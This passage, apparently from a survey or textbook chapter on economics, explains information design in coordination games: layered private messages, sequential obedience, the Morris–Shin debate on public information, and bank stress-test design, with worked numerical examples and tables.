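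A more cautious government assumes worst-case selection: whatever signals the government chooses, the firms will play the equilibrium with the least investment. A public signal then produces investment only if a firm would invest even when it expects to be the only one, which requires the firm's belief in Bad to be below 0.355. The bad-state rate must therefore stay below 0.55. It can come arbitrarily close to 0.55 but cannot reach it, because at 0.55 a firm that expects to invest alone is indifferent, and in the worst equilibrium it does not invest.

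### Private messages in layers

Private messages do better because the government can first make sure that one firm invests and then use this to persuade the other. Suppose firm 1 always hears "invest" in Good and hears it with probability just below 0.55 in Bad. Investing is then dominant for firm 1 after this message. Let firm 2 hear "invest" whenever firm 1 does, and also on some further occasions in Bad. If firm 2 hears it with total probability p₂ in Bad, its gain from investing is proportional to

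0.65 − 0.9 × 0.55 − (p₂ − 0.55),

because it earns the bonus except on the further occasions, when it invests alone. The gain is positive if p₂ is below 0.705. The average bad-state rate of the two firms is then close to 0.6275, and no equilibrium has less investment.

Mathevet and colleagues use longer chains of this kind to solve a symmetric investment game under worst-case selection. The first private message makes investing a dominant strategy for the player who receives it. Each later message makes investing optimal for a player who expects only those with earlier messages to invest.

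A chain with three layers is enough for the two firms. The version below adapts a structure that *Persuasion of interacting receivers* (Zeng, 2026) gives for a similar game. Firm 1 receives message 1 or 3 and firm 2 receives message 1 or 2, or both receive "stay out". The probabilities in Bad for the first three rows must be slightly lower than the table shows to make every incentive strict.

| Firm 1's message | Firm 2's message | Probability in Good | Probability in Bad |
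|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.526 | 0.289 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.474 | 0.261 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.082 |
| Stay out | Stay out | 0 | 0.368 |

- Message 1 makes investing dominant for either firm. For firm 1, the gain in Good is 0.55 × 0.526, or 0.289, which just covers a loss of 1 with probability 0.289 in Bad. The same calculation works for firm 2.
- Firm 2 with message 2 can count on firm 1 to invest after message 1. Its gain of 0.65 × 0.526 in Good just covers 0.9 × 0.289 + 0.082, its loss in Bad if firm 1 stays out after message 3.
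- Firm 1 with message 3 now knows that firm 2 will invest after either of its messages. Its gain of 0.65 × 0.474 just covers 0.9 × (0.261 + 0.082).

Both firms therefore invest in Bad with probability close to 0.632, the sum of the first three entries in the last column. If the government replaced all the numbered messages with the single message "invest", each firm would still be willing to invest if the other did. But both would hold a belief of 0.387, and both staying out would be an equilibrium again, because neither firm would receive a message that made investing dominant.

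### Sequential obedience

In *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020) establish what a designer can achieve under worst-case selection with any number of players and any information structure. Each player either acts or does not, and gains more from acting when others act. They also make a dominance-state assumption, that in some state acting is dominant for everyone. The state Good satisfies this assumption for the firms.

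Their central condition is sequential obedience. Although all players choose at the same time, the designer places those who are to act in a hypothetical random order, which may depend on the state. Each of them must be willing to act without knowing her position and while expecting only those before her to act.

Let γ be a list of the players who act, in order, and let ν(γ, θ) be the probability of that list and state θ. Write Bᵢ(γ) for the players who come before player i in the list, and dᵢ(S, θ) for player i's gain from acting when the other players who act are those in S. Sequential obedience requires that, for every player i who ever acts,

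Σ ν(γ, θ) dᵢ(Bᵢ(γ), θ) > 0,

where the sum runs over all states and all lists that include i. Ordinary obedience to a recommendation to act has the same form, except that player i counts on everyone else in the list and the inequality is weak.

The theorem has two directions:

- If an outcome arises in the lowest equilibrium of some information structure, it agrees with the prior and satisfies obedience and sequential obedience.
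- If an outcome meets these conditions, and everyone acts with positive probability in the dominance state, some information structure produces it in its lowest equilibrium.

The proof of the first part starts with nobody acting. The players take turns, and each switches to acting after any signal that makes this strictly better, given the switches so far. Further switches by others only make acting more attractive, so nobody wants to switch back, and the process leads to the lowest equilibrium. The combination of signals determines the order in which players switch. Each switch is strictly worthwhile given the earlier ones, so a player's average gain over all her switches, which is the left side of the inequality, is also positive.

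Morris and colleagues prove the second part by building an information structure from the random order. The steps below show this construction for the two firms and a target rate of 0.6 in Bad.

1. Always in Good, and with probability 0.6 in Bad, toss a fair coin to decide which firm comes first. In the remaining cases, tell both firms to stay out.
2. Draw a whole number m, starting from 0, with probability η(1 − η)ᵐ. If η is small, neighbouring numbers are almost equally likely.
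3. Privately send the number m + 1 to the first firm and m + 2 to the second.
4. In a small fraction ε of the cases in Good, send the number 1 to both firms instead. This fraction must be much larger than η.

A firm that receives 1 is nearly certain that the state is Good, so it invests. Suppose a firm receives a higher number and any firm with a lower number invests. If it is first, the other firm has the next number up and, in the worst case, does not invest. If it is second, the other firm has the next number down and invests. Up to a common factor, investing is worth 0.55 − 0.6 = −0.05 in the first case and 0.65 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.11 in the second. The two cases are almost equally likely, so the average is about 0.03 and the firm invests. The same reasoning applies to each higher number in turn, so firms invest whatever number they receive. The designer chooses the signals to start this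 infection argument. It works only if firms are uncertain about their position, because a firm that knew it was first would not invest unless it had received 1.

### The limit of 0.632

For a general bad-state rate p, the gains from the two positions sum to

(0.55 − p) + (0.65 − 0.9p) = 1.2 − 1.9p,

which is positive if p is below 1.2/1.9, or 0.632. To see that no other information structure does better, add the two firms' sequential obedience conditions. If both always invest in Good, and both invest in Bad with probability r, the sum is 1.2 − 2p + 0.1r, where p is now their average rate. Only the second firm in the order can count on the bonus, so it appears once for each time both invest. Since r cannot exceed p, the sum cannot be positive if p is 0.632 or more. Investing less often in Good would only lower the sum. The strict inequality means that the government can approach 0.632 but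 not reach it.

At this limit, a firm that is not told to stay out assigns an average probability of 0.387 to the Bad state. Investing stops being risk dominant at the same probability. A firm that does not know its position can count on the other to invest half the time, so it makes the same calculation as a firm that thinks the other is equally likely to invest or stay out.

| Signals and selection | Limit of the bad-state rate | Average share of firms investing |
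|---|---|---|
| Public, best case | 0.722 | 0.861 |
| Private, worst case | 0.632 | 0.816 |
| Public, worst case | 0.55 | 0.775 |

Replacing the strict inequality in the definition with a weak one gives conditions that describe all the outcomes the designer can reach or approach. These conditions are linear in the probabilities ν, so the designer's problem is again a finite linear programme. Morris and colleagues also show that a designer who wants more players to act loses nothing by insisting on a unique equilibrium outcome. For any outcome that meets the conditions, the designer can reach or approach one with at least as much action, using structures that have only one equilibrium outcome. They extend the necessary condition to games with more than two actions, but leave open whether it is sufficient in general.

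### Potentials and perfect coordination

Checking every order takes a lot of work when there are many players. It is unnecessary in a game with a potential function Φ, because the players' gains as they switch to acting one by one add up to the same total in every order. For the two firms, if Φ is 0 when neither invests, then when both invest it is −1.9 in Bad and 1.2 in Good. The sum 1.2 − 1.9p is therefore proportional to the average potential of the outcome.

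A positive average potential means that the players' gains are positive in total, but each player's own gain must also be positive. Morris and colleagues show that a suitable random order always exists if everyone acts together or nobody does, and the potential is convex. In their definition, convexity means that for every group S of the n players,

Φ(S, θ) ≤ (|S|/n) Φ(everyone, θ).

This holds automatically if the players have the same payoffs, and it continues to hold if their payoffs are not too different.

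In the main example, two firms decide whether to invest. Investing costs 7 for firm 1 and 8 for firm 2. A firm that invests gains 3 if the other firm also invests and, separately, 9 if the state is Good. The two states are equally likely, and the designer wants to maximize the expected number of firms that invest.

Under best-case selection, the designer should treat the firms differently. Firm 1 always invests, while firm 2 always invests when the state is Good and invests with probability 4/5 when it is Bad, so the expected number of investing firms is 1.9. But firm 1 receives no information under this design and would stay out if it expected firm 2 to stay out, so there is also an equilibrium in which neither firm ever invests.

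Under worst-case selection, the firms should always act alike despite their different costs. The potential when both invest is −12 in Bad and 6 in Good, so both can invest in Bad with probability up to 1/2. At that maximum, the expected number of firms investing is 1.5. With only public signals, both invest only if firm 1 is willing to invest alone, which limits the probability in Bad to 2/7 and the expected number to 1.286.

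The random order offsets the difference in costs. Firm 1 comes first two-thirds of the time, so firm 2 can count on firm 1 more often than firm 1 can count on firm 2. Firm 1's average gain in Good is (2/3) × 2 + (1/3) × 5 = 3, and firm 2's is (2/3) × 4 + (1/3) × 1 = 3. In Bad, each loses 6 on average. Convexity requires the costs to differ by no more than 3, the benefit from investing together. With a larger difference, even putting firm 1 first every time would not equalize their average payoffs.

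Morris and colleagues prove that if the potential is convex and the designer does not value partial participation too highly, perfect coordination is optimal under worst-case selection, meaning that either everyone acts or no one does. The problem then resembles persuading a single agent, with the potential in place of the agent's payoff. Everyone acts in all states where joint action has positive potential. The designer then adds other states until the average potential across the states where everyone acts falls to zero, starting with those where joint action lowers the potential least per unit of benefit to the designer.

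This result does not cover a government that wants at least one firm to invest and does not care about the second. In the game with the 0.1 bonus, such a government should still toss a coin in Bad to decide which firm hears "invest". Each firm then hears "invest" in Bad with probability 0.5. Because this is below 0.55, investing is dominant after the message, and the design works in every equilibrium without layers.

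### Defending a regime

Li, Song and Zhao (2023) solve the worst-case problem for a designer who wants to protect a status quo, such as a currency peg, from attack. Morris and colleagues derive the same outcome from the potential. As in the earlier model of such attacks, c is the cost of attacking and θ the strength of the status quo. A person who refrains does better than an attacker by c if the status quo survives and worse by 1 − c if it falls.

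With a large population, the potential of nobody attacking is the average of this gain as the share of people who refrain rises from 0 to 1. For θ between 0 and 1, the status quo falls if that share is below 1 − θ, so the potential is c − (1 − θ). If θ is above 1, the status quo survives any attack and the potential is c. The designer does best by having nobody attack when θ is above a threshold θ* and everybody attack when it is below. The designer sets θ* so that the average potential over all values of θ above it is zero.

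For example, suppose θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.3, and c is 0.2. The worst equilibrium under different kinds of information is as follows.

| What people learn | The status quo falls if θ is below |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows θ | 1 |
| The best public announcement | 0.925 |
| θ with tiny private errors | 0.8 |
| The best private messages | 0.4 |

Private errors alone improve on common knowledge, because they rule out attacks that succeed only if nearly everyone joins. The designer's messages do better still by combining states below 0.8, where people would otherwise attack, with stronger states in which people have reason to refrain. According to Morris and colleagues, Li and co-authors also find the unique best design for a designer who can use at most K signals, and show that it approaches the optimum with unlimited signals as K grows.

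Layers are unnecessary in some large games where an action becomes less attractive as more people take it. *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (2025) studies populations so large that no individual affects the outcome, and describes behaviour by the share of people taking each action. If the potential is strictly concave in these shares, plain recommendations can produce any Bayes correlated outcome with finitely many possible recommendations and shares that are rational numbers, whichever equilibrium people play. The result covers congestion, where a road becomes slower as more drivers use it, and competition between firms that choose quantities.

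The shape of the potential explains the contrast with coordination games. A strictly concave potential has only one peak, so the game has only one equilibrium. In a coordination game, each person who acts makes acting more attractive to the next, so the potential is convex and can have a peak at each end, one where everybody acts and one where nobody does.

### When recommendations are enough

The revelation principle allowed a designer to replace every signal with a recommendation to take the action it leads to. In *What it is to Obey*, Whitmeyer (2026) asks which designers can rely on this in every game with an uncertain state. Whitmeyer's designer reduces all the payoffs she could get from the equilibria of an information structure to a single value, which must lie between the worst and the best and change continuously with them. Recommendations are enough in every such game if and only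 if this value is always the best payoff. A designer who gives even a little weight to worse equilibria will sometimes need to tell the players more than what to do.

The proof uses a game in which two agents each have two actions, one of which is randomly selected as that agent's target. One agent is also randomly made the leader and the other the follower. The leader cares only about choosing his own target. The follower wants to choose his target if the leader chooses his own, and the other action otherwise. The table gives the leader's payoff first.

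| | Follower chooses target | Follower chooses other action |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses target | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Leader chooses other action | −1, −2 | −1, 1 |

The designer wants both agents to choose their targets. She gets 1 if both do, 0 if neither does, and −0.5 if only one does. To get 1, she must tell each agent which action is his target. With only two possible recommendations for each agent, she cannot also tell them their roles. Each agent then thinks he is equally likely to be leader or follower, and his expected payoffs, averaged over the two roles, are as follows.

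| | Agent 2 chooses target | Agent 2 chooses other action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses target | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Agent 1 chooses other action | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The agents now have a coordination problem. In one equilibrium, both follow their recommendations. In another, both do the opposite, which gives the designer 0. In a third, each randomizes equally, which also gives her 0 on average. If the designer announces the roles as well, the leader chooses his target whatever the follower does, and the follower then does the same. The intended equilibrium, which gives her 1, becomes the only one, although the announcement does not change what either agent should do in it.

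In games where the payoffs are certain, by contrast, Whitmeyer shows that recommendations are enough for a completely pessimistic designer as well. Players can always ignore their signals, so no device can remove an equilibrium of the original game, and the designer can do no better in the worst case than recommend the worst of these equilibria. Recommendations are also enough in these games for some designers between the two extremes, such as one who values a device at its best payoff minus a fixed penalty, or at its worst payoff if that is higher.

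Zeng examines what a designer must disclose besides a recommended action. In this framework, a selection rule determines each player's action for every belief about the state, the others' actions and the others' beliefs. The designer divides these beliefs into cells so that a player's choice is the same throughout a cell. Each player learns only which cell contains her belief and which action to take. These signals can reproduce any equilibrium outcome if linear inequalities define the cells. The definition may take several rounds, with the inequalities in each later round referring to the cells of the round before.

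When the designer merges two messages, the player's new belief is an average of the old ones. Because the inequalities are linear, the average satisfies them if both old beliefs do, so merging messages that lead to the same action doesn't change that action. In some models of voting, people vote for a policy if they prefer it given their own information, whatever the others might know. A single straight boundary separates the beliefs that lead to "yes" from those that lead to "no", so the designer only needs to recommend a vote to each person.

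Under worst-case selection in the investment game with costs of 7 and 8, the beliefs that lead to investing form many cells. The first contains beliefs that make investing dominant. The next contains beliefs that make investing the only good choice for a player who expects players with beliefs in the first cell to invest, and so on. Plain recommendations merge these cells and lose the first one, as in the earlier example with numbered messages. Zeng finds that the designer needs at most three messages per player to approach the maximum of 1.5 in this game. Zeng contrasts this private design with an "entirely public" one by Morris and colleagues, but their construction also sends private numbers to the players.

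### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

One argument for worst-case selection is that people often keep doing what they did before. Morris and colleagues cite Cooper (1994), who argues that players leave a default action only when another is uniquely rationalizable, meaning it is the only choice left after they rule out unreasonable behaviour by the others. If the default is not investing, players end up in the lowest equilibrium. Morris and colleagues also mention contracts where the worst equilibrium for the designer is the best one for the players, who then have good reason to choose it.

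The best-case optimum in the firms' game is also implausible because the government misleads the firms so often that they expect to gain nothing from investing together. They therefore have no common interest in the equilibrium the government needs. The government could leave them a small gain by misleading them slightly less often, but each firm would still have to be almost certain that the other would invest before investing itself.

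The government gives up little investment by guarding against this risk. The layered messages guarantee an average investment share close to 0.816, while the best-case forecast achieves 0.861 in one equilibrium and 0 in the other. A government that maximizes expected investment should therefore choose the layered messages if it thinks the bad equilibrium has more than about a 5 per cent chance. With costs of 7 and 8, it gives up a larger fraction. The layered messages yield 1.5 and the best-case forecast yields 1.9, so the government should choose the layered messages only if the chance of the bad equilibrium is above 21 per cent.

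The objection that worst-case selection is too pessimistic is more convincing at intermediate beliefs. If the public forecast has a bad-state rate just below 0.632, the equilibrium in which both firms invest is risk dominant and gives each firm a higher payoff than the one in which both stay out. Many people would expect the firms to invest, in which case a public forecast would do as well as the layered private messages and be simpler. The private messages are valuable to a government that does not want to rely on this expectation, since public signals guarantee it only 0.55.

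Worst-case design also relies on people reasoning well. In the version with random numbers, if η is 0.01, a firm's number is about 100 on average, so the firm needs about 100 steps of reasoning to conclude that investing is its only reasonable choice. A firm that stops earlier may stay out. The version with three layers needs at most three steps, so it is safer if the government doubts that firms will follow a long chain of reasoning. Both versions fail if the firms can compare messages. Morris and colleagues show that the designer can then do no better than a public signal.

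## Public announcements to agents who hold private information

Central banks and bank regulators usually have to tell everyone the same thing, and their audiences already have private information. According to *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022), a designer who defends a regime against attack does strictly worse with public signals than with private ones, which let the designer tell some people the regime's true strength and others a slightly higher figure. A public announcement also affects how much people use their private information.

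### The weight people give to a public signal

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study a large population in which each person i chooses a number aᵢ. Everyone wants to be close to the state θ and also close to everyone else, as in Keynes's comparison of financial markets to a beauty contest. The payoff is

uᵢ = −(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² − r(Lᵢ − L̄),

where Lᵢ is the average squared distance between aᵢ and the others' choices, L̄ is the population average of Lᵢ, and r, between 0 and 1, is the weight on matching others. The second term averages to zero across the population, so a person who moves closer to the crowd gains only at other people's expense. Welfare therefore depends only on how far people's choices are from θ. But each person does best to choose

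aᵢ = (1 − r)Eᵢ[θ] + rEᵢ[ā],

where ā is the average choice and Eᵢ is person i's expectation.

Everyone sees a public signal y about θ with precision α, and each person i sees a private signal xᵢ with precision β. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the signal's error. The errors are normal and independent, and every value of θ is equally likely before anyone sees a signal, so person i's best estimate of θ is (αy + βxᵢ)/(α + β).

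Suppose the others put weight k on their private signals and 1 − k on the public one. Person i then expects ā to be kEᵢ[θ] + (1 − k)y, and her best choice puts weight (1 − r + rk)β/(α + β) on xᵢ. In equilibrium this weight must equal k, so

k = (1 − r)β / [α + (1 − r)β].

People act as if the precision of their private signals were multiplied by 1 − r, because the public signal is better evidence about other people's estimates. If the two signals are equally precise (α = β), a person's estimate of θ puts weight 1/2 on her private signal, her estimate of the average estimate puts 1/4 on it, and her estimate of the average of those estimates puts 1/8 on it. Higher-order expectations approach the public signal, and a person who wants to match others has to take these expectations into account.

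Morris and Shin prove that this equilibrium is the only one, whatever the values of r, α and β. In this model a better public signal cannot create or remove equilibria, as it can in a currency attack, but it can make the single equilibrium worse. The average squared distance from θ is

[α + (1 − r)²β] / [α + (1 − r)β]².

Differentiating with respect to α shows that this loss rises with public precision if and only if

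α < (2r − 1)(1 − r)β.

The condition requires r > 1/2. A more precise public signal contains less noise, but people also give it more weight, and its noise affects everyone in the same direction. More private precision always reduces the loss, and more public precision also reduces it if people have no private signals to neglect. The table sets r = 3/4 and β = 1.

| Public precision α | Weight on y in the best estimate | Weight on y in equilibrium | Loss in equilibrium | Loss if people chose their best estimates |
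|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Morris and Shin conclude that officials should be wary of publishing provisional figures to a well-informed market. They mention that Australia moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because noise in the monthly figures was making markets too volatile.

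### The dispute over transparency

Many readers took the result as a case against central bank transparency. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on the original article, accepts the model but disputes this reading. The product (2r − 1)(1 − r) has a maximum of 1/8, at r = 3/4. More public precision can therefore lower welfare only if the public signal is less than one eighth as precise as a single person's private signal. At r = 5/8 or 7/8, the threshold is 3/32. Svensson finds such low relative precision very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on collecting and analysing data than any private agent. He also cites evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts are more accurate than private ones.

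The choice may also be between publishing and staying silent, rather than between slightly different levels of precision. Setting the loss equal to 1/β, its value without a public signal, gives a threshold of α = (2r − 1)β. This is always below β, so a public signal at least as precise as the private ones is better than none. Svensson adds that some public information always exists, so having none is not a realistic alternative.

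In their 2006 reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accept these conclusions but point out that the threshold can be high when r is close to 1. At r = 0.95, a public signal must be at least 90 per cent as precise as the private ones to be worth publishing. They also question the assumption of independent errors, because a mistaken conventional wisdom would affect everyone's information at once.

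Their example has two agents with r = 0.5. Each agent's private signal is θ + z/2 + εᵢ/2, where z is an error the agents share. The central bank has two signals. The first has an unrelated error, and the second, θ + ωz, contains the shared error. All these errors have variance 1. If ω = 1, combining the bank's two signals instead of publishing only the first halves the variance of the announcement's error. But it raises the loss from 0.347 to 0.389, because the combined announcement repeats an error that is already in the private signals.

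Svensson replies that ω = 1/2 is more sensible, since a bank that averaged many private signals would obtain exactly θ + z/2. In that case both agents follow the combined announcement alone, and the loss is only 0.2. The original model gives a competent central bank little reason to withhold its estimates. The case for caution depends on whether the bank shares the market's mistakes, which the model does not determine.

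### When coordination is worth having

Svensson did not change the payoffs, but they matter more than the relative precision of the signals. In the beauty contest, matching others has no social value by assumption. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) allows other payoffs and compares the equilibrium degree of coordination with the socially optimal degree. The equilibrium degree is how far a person's best choice moves when she expects the average choice to move by one unit. The socially optimal degree is the response that would lead people to make the best joint use of their information without sharing it. In the beauty contest, the equilibrium degree is r and the optimal degree is 0.

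Now suppose people choose how much to invest in a new sector. A person who invests k gets

[(1 − a)θ + aK]k − k²/2,

where K is average investment and a is between 0 and 1/2. Her best choice is (1 − a)E[θ] + aE[K], so the equilibrium degree of coordination is a. The optimal degree is 2a, because a person who invests more also raises the return to everyone else and ignores this benefit. These investors coordinate too little.

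Noise in the public signal causes errors that everyone shares, whereas noise in private signals causes individual errors that make people's choices differ. In the beauty contest, shared and individual errors of the same size reduce welfare equally. In the investment model, a shared error reduces welfare only 1 − 2a times as much as an individual error of the same size, or 40 per cent as much at a = 0.3, because people who overinvest together raise one another's returns. Giving extra weight to the public signal is therefore desirable in the investment model, and a more precise public signal always raises welfare, even if it makes total investment more volatile.

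Angeletos and Pavan prove a general version for economies that would be efficient if everyone knew the state. More precise public information cannot lower welfare in these economies if the equilibrium degree of coordination is at least zero and at most the optimal degree. They use this to explain why Hellwig and Roca found that public information always helps in models where firms set prices. Differences between firms' prices reduce welfare in those models, so the firms' desire to match one another's prices is, if anything, too weak.

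If the economy is inefficient even when everyone knows the state, public or private information can do harm without any motive to coordinate. Suppose investing k pays θk − k²/2 − λθK, where θ averages zero, K is average investment, and the last term is a cost that people's investment imposes on others. If everyone knows θ, each person invests θ and gets (1/2 − λ)θ², which is −0.3θ² when λ = 0.8. If people know nothing about θ, they invest nothing and get 0. Angeletos and Pavan suggest that a central bank could have reason to be vague about shocks to distortions such as monopoly markups, but not about shocks to productivity.

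### Letting the weakest cases fail

So far the official could choose only how noisy to make an announcement. A designer who commits to a rule can also decide which states lead to the same announcement. In *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games* (Goldstein and Huang 2016), a policymaker defending a regime commits to abandon it whenever its strength is below a threshold. If people see that the policymaker has not abandoned the regime, they learn that its strength is not below the threshold, so fewer of them attack.

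A bank that relies on short-term funding illustrates how much a public announcement can achieve. Each of many investors can pay c to fund the bank and gets back 1 if it survives. The bank survives if the share of investors who fund it is above 1 − θ, so it always fails if θ is 0 or less and always survives if θ is above 1. Every θ is equally likely beforehand, and each investor observes θ with an independent normal error of standard deviation σ. As in other global games, without an announcement the bank fails if θ is below c.

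Now let the regulator close every bank with θ at or below t and pass the rest. Suppose that investors expected banks to default up to some strength d above t. An investor at the cutoff that produces this default point would give survival a probability of d without the test. After a pass, she rules out strengths below t, which raises the probability to

d / Φ(Φ⁻¹(d) + (d − t)/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and the denominator is the probability she already gave to θ above t. If this ratio is above c for every d between t and 1, no such run can be an equilibrium, and everyone funds a bank that passes. The table gives the lowest such threshold for c = 0.5. The regulator has to set t slightly above it.

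| Private error σ | Default without a test if θ is below | Default with the best threshold if θ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.181 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.310 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.390 |

The test has to be tougher when investors are better informed, because a pass then tells them less that they did not already know.

The regulator must close weak banks to save the others. A bank with θ = 0.15 could survive if it received a pass and everyone funded it, so the regulator would like to pass it too. But if σ is 0.2 and the regulator passes every bank with θ above 0, banks with θ up to about 0.497 default in the worst equilibrium. The pass then has almost no effect, because investors whose signals are near 0.5 were already nearly certain that θ was above 0.

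### Acting alike for different reasons

In *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, Inostroza and Pavan (2025) let the policymaker choose any rule for turning θ into a public announcement, not only a threshold. The rule can be deterministic or random and can have any number of grades. Investors combine the announcement with their private signals. The policymaker assumes worst-case selection, so investors fund the bank only if eliminating dominated strategies leaves them no other choice. A policymaker who trusted them to play the good equilibrium could simply announce whether θ was above 0.

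Inostroza and Pavan prove that the policymaker never needs an announcement after which some investors fund the bank and others do not, because the policymaker can improve any rule that leads to such mixed behaviour.

1. Take the old rule and work out, for each θ and each announcement, whether the bank would survive in the worst case.
2. Publish the old announcement together with this result, "survives" or "defaults".
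3. After "survives", each investor removes from her beliefs the states in which the bank would have defaulted. The relative probabilities of the remaining states do not change.
4. In the states she removes, funding the bank would have lost her money, and this was also true at every earlier round of elimination. Funding therefore becomes more attractive at every round, and in the end everyone does it.
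5. After "defaults", everyone knows that θ is at most 1, so refusing to fund the bank is an equilibrium, and in the worst case everyone refuses.

The bank survives in the same states as before, and no investor is worse off. This requires proof because good news about a bank may not make an investor more optimistic about what other investors believe. The proof works because the added news rules out exactly the states in which funding the bank was a mistake.

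After the bank passes the test, investors can predict each other's actions, but they must not be able to tell why others act. Some fund the bank because their private signals make funding worthwhile whatever anyone else does, while others fund it only because they expect the first group to. If all investors held the same beliefs, a pass would work only if it made funding dominant for all of them, which requires a tougher test.

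The investment example shows the same effect with two firms. If the government can use only the public forecast, "high" is sure to make both firms invest only if f, the probability of forecasting "high" in Bad, is below 0.55. Now give each firm a private signal that is correct with probability 0.52, with independent errors. At f = 0.58, a firm that sees "high" and a good private signal assigns probability 0.349 to Bad, so investing is dominant. A firm with a bad signal assigns probability 0.386 to Bad and would not invest alone, but it assigns probability 0.505 to the other firm having a good signal, which is just high enough for it to invest too. The limit on f rises to 0.584. If the private signals are correct with probability 0.6, the limit falls to 0.424, because a firm with a bad signal is then much more pessimistic.

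### When pass or fail is enough

The improved rule may still need several kinds of pass. Inostroza and Pavan show that a single pass grade is enough if private signals satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property. Let p(x | θ) be the probability density of private signal x in state θ. The property requires that, for any signals x′ < x″ and states θ′ < θ″,

p(x″ | θ″) p(x′ | θ′) ≥ p(x″ | θ′) p(x′ | θ″).

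When higher signals are relatively more likely in higher states, as they are with normal errors, no public announcement can reverse which of two investors is more optimistic, so investors always follow a cutoff rule. If everyone funds the bank after each of several pass grades, an investor at any possible cutoff expects a gain after each of them. She also expects a gain if the regulator merges the grades, because her new expectation is an average of the old ones.

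When the property fails, merging grades can bring back the run. In Inostroza and Pavan's example, θ is uniform between −1 and 2 and investors receive one of two signals, L or H. The probability of L is 2/3 if θ is in (0, 1/3), [2/3, 5/6), [1, 7/6) or [4/3, 5/3), and 1/3 for other values of θ above 0. The cost c of funding the bank is between 1/2 and 8/15.

Suppose the regulator passes every bank with θ above 0 and announces nothing else. Whichever signal an investor has, she then assigns probability 1/2 to θ being above 1, where the bank survives without help. This probability is less than c, so she won't fund the bank if nobody else does. No other pass/fail rule can save every bank with θ above 0.

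The regulator can save them by also announcing whether a passing bank is "intermediate" (θ between 5/6 and 7/6) or "extreme" (any other θ above 0).

| Announcement | Who funds the bank regardless of others | Probability they give to survival without help | Who follows | Probability they give to survival with the first group's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, extreme | Investors with H | 8/15 | Investors with L | at least 11/15 |
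| Pass, intermediate | Investors with L | 2/3 | Investors with H | 1 |

After "extreme", two thirds of investors have H when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and one third have it when θ is between 2/3 and 5/6. In both ranges there are enough of them to save the bank by themselves, so investors with L need only believe that θ is above 1/3. After "intermediate", investors with L are the optimists. When θ is below 1, they make up at least a third of the population, and a sixth would be enough to save the bank. The extra detail does not change what anyone should do after a pass. It works because it makes different groups the optimists in different states, so one group is always willing to go first.

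### Passing a weaker bank and failing a stronger one

Even when two grades are enough, the best rule may not pass every bank above some threshold. Take c = 0.5 again, but let each investor's signal be uniformly distributed within 0.1 of θ. The hardest default point to rule out is 0.5. The investor at the corresponding cutoff has a signal of 0.5, so she knows θ is between 0.4 and 0.6. The best threshold is just above 0.4, because a lower one would leave her beliefs unchanged and the run would remain an equilibrium.

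The same investor is also indifferent to what happens to banks that she knows are weaker than the one she is considering, so the regulator can also pass banks between 0.368 and 0.388 while still failing those between 0.388 and 0.4. Investors at cutoffs that correspond to default points well below 0.5 expect enough gain to tolerate the extra weak banks. Investors at cutoffs that correspond to default points near 0.5 have almost no gain to spare, and they would be affected if banks just below 0.4 passed. The rule saves more banks than any threshold rule can, although some of the banks it fails are stronger than some it passes.

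Inostroza and Pavan find similar improvements with normal errors, in the environment that Goldstein and Huang studied with threshold rules. When private information is very precise, the best deterministic rule passes and fails banks in many narrow, alternating bands below θ = c. A wide band of passing banks would make a run possible again, because investors would become nearly certain that θ was inside it, nearly certain that others were nearly certain too, and so on.

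A threshold becomes optimal if saving stronger banks is sufficiently more valuable to the regulator. Consider two banks that would both default if investors used the cutoff x, with strengths θ₀ < θ₁. Let b(θ) be the payoff, a negative number, from funding a bank that defaults. To pass the stronger bank without making the investor at x unwilling to fund, the regulator has to fail the weaker one with a probability that is larger by a factor of

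p(x | θ₁)b(θ₁) / [p(x | θ₀)b(θ₀)].

The exchange is worthwhile if the ratio of the regulator's gains from saving the two banks is above this number. Inostroza and Pavan require this to hold at every relevant cutoff. They also require that the investor at the highest relevant cutoff cannot rule out that the bank is beyond saving. This second requirement always holds with normal errors but fails in the example with uniform errors. If the regulator cares only about the number of defaults, the ratio of gains is 1, and a threshold may not be best.

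These complications arise only when there are several investors and they have private information. The best rule would be a threshold if investors had no signals of their own, or if there were a single investor who shared the regulator's wish to avoid default.

### Bank stress tests

A stress test estimates how a bank would cope with bad economic conditions, and supervisors often publish the results to prevent runs. In Inostroza and Pavan's analysis, the ideal test leaves no doubt about whether investors will fund the bank but does not make them agree on how sound it is. If supervisors instead published an exact and fully credible estimate of θ, everyone would agree about the bank, but any bank with θ at or below 1 could suffer a run.

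To follow the advice, the regulator has to measure a bank's strength and know how investors' private information varies with it, since this determines how weak a passing bank can be. Inostroza and Pavan leave for future work the case where the regulator is unsure where investors get their information. They do allow for later shocks that neither the regulator nor investors can foresee, in which case a pass still makes everyone fund the bank but no longer guarantees its survival. Making everyone act alike can then hurt the regulator, because nobody funds a bank when investors would expect a loss, even if the bank might have survived. The result still holds if, on average, the regulator loses no more from this than it gains from having everyone fund the other banks.

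For a simple pass/fail test, the regulator also needs the likelihood ratio property, which is plausible if investors all make noisy estimates of the same balance sheet, but less so if some are better at spotting moderate trouble and others at spotting extremes. To justify a single pass mark, the regulator would have to argue that saving a stronger bank is sufficiently more valuable than saving a weaker one. A rule that alternates between passing and failing bands would be hard to defend to a bank that failed while a weaker rival passed, so a regulator might prefer a single pass mark even if it saves fewer banks.

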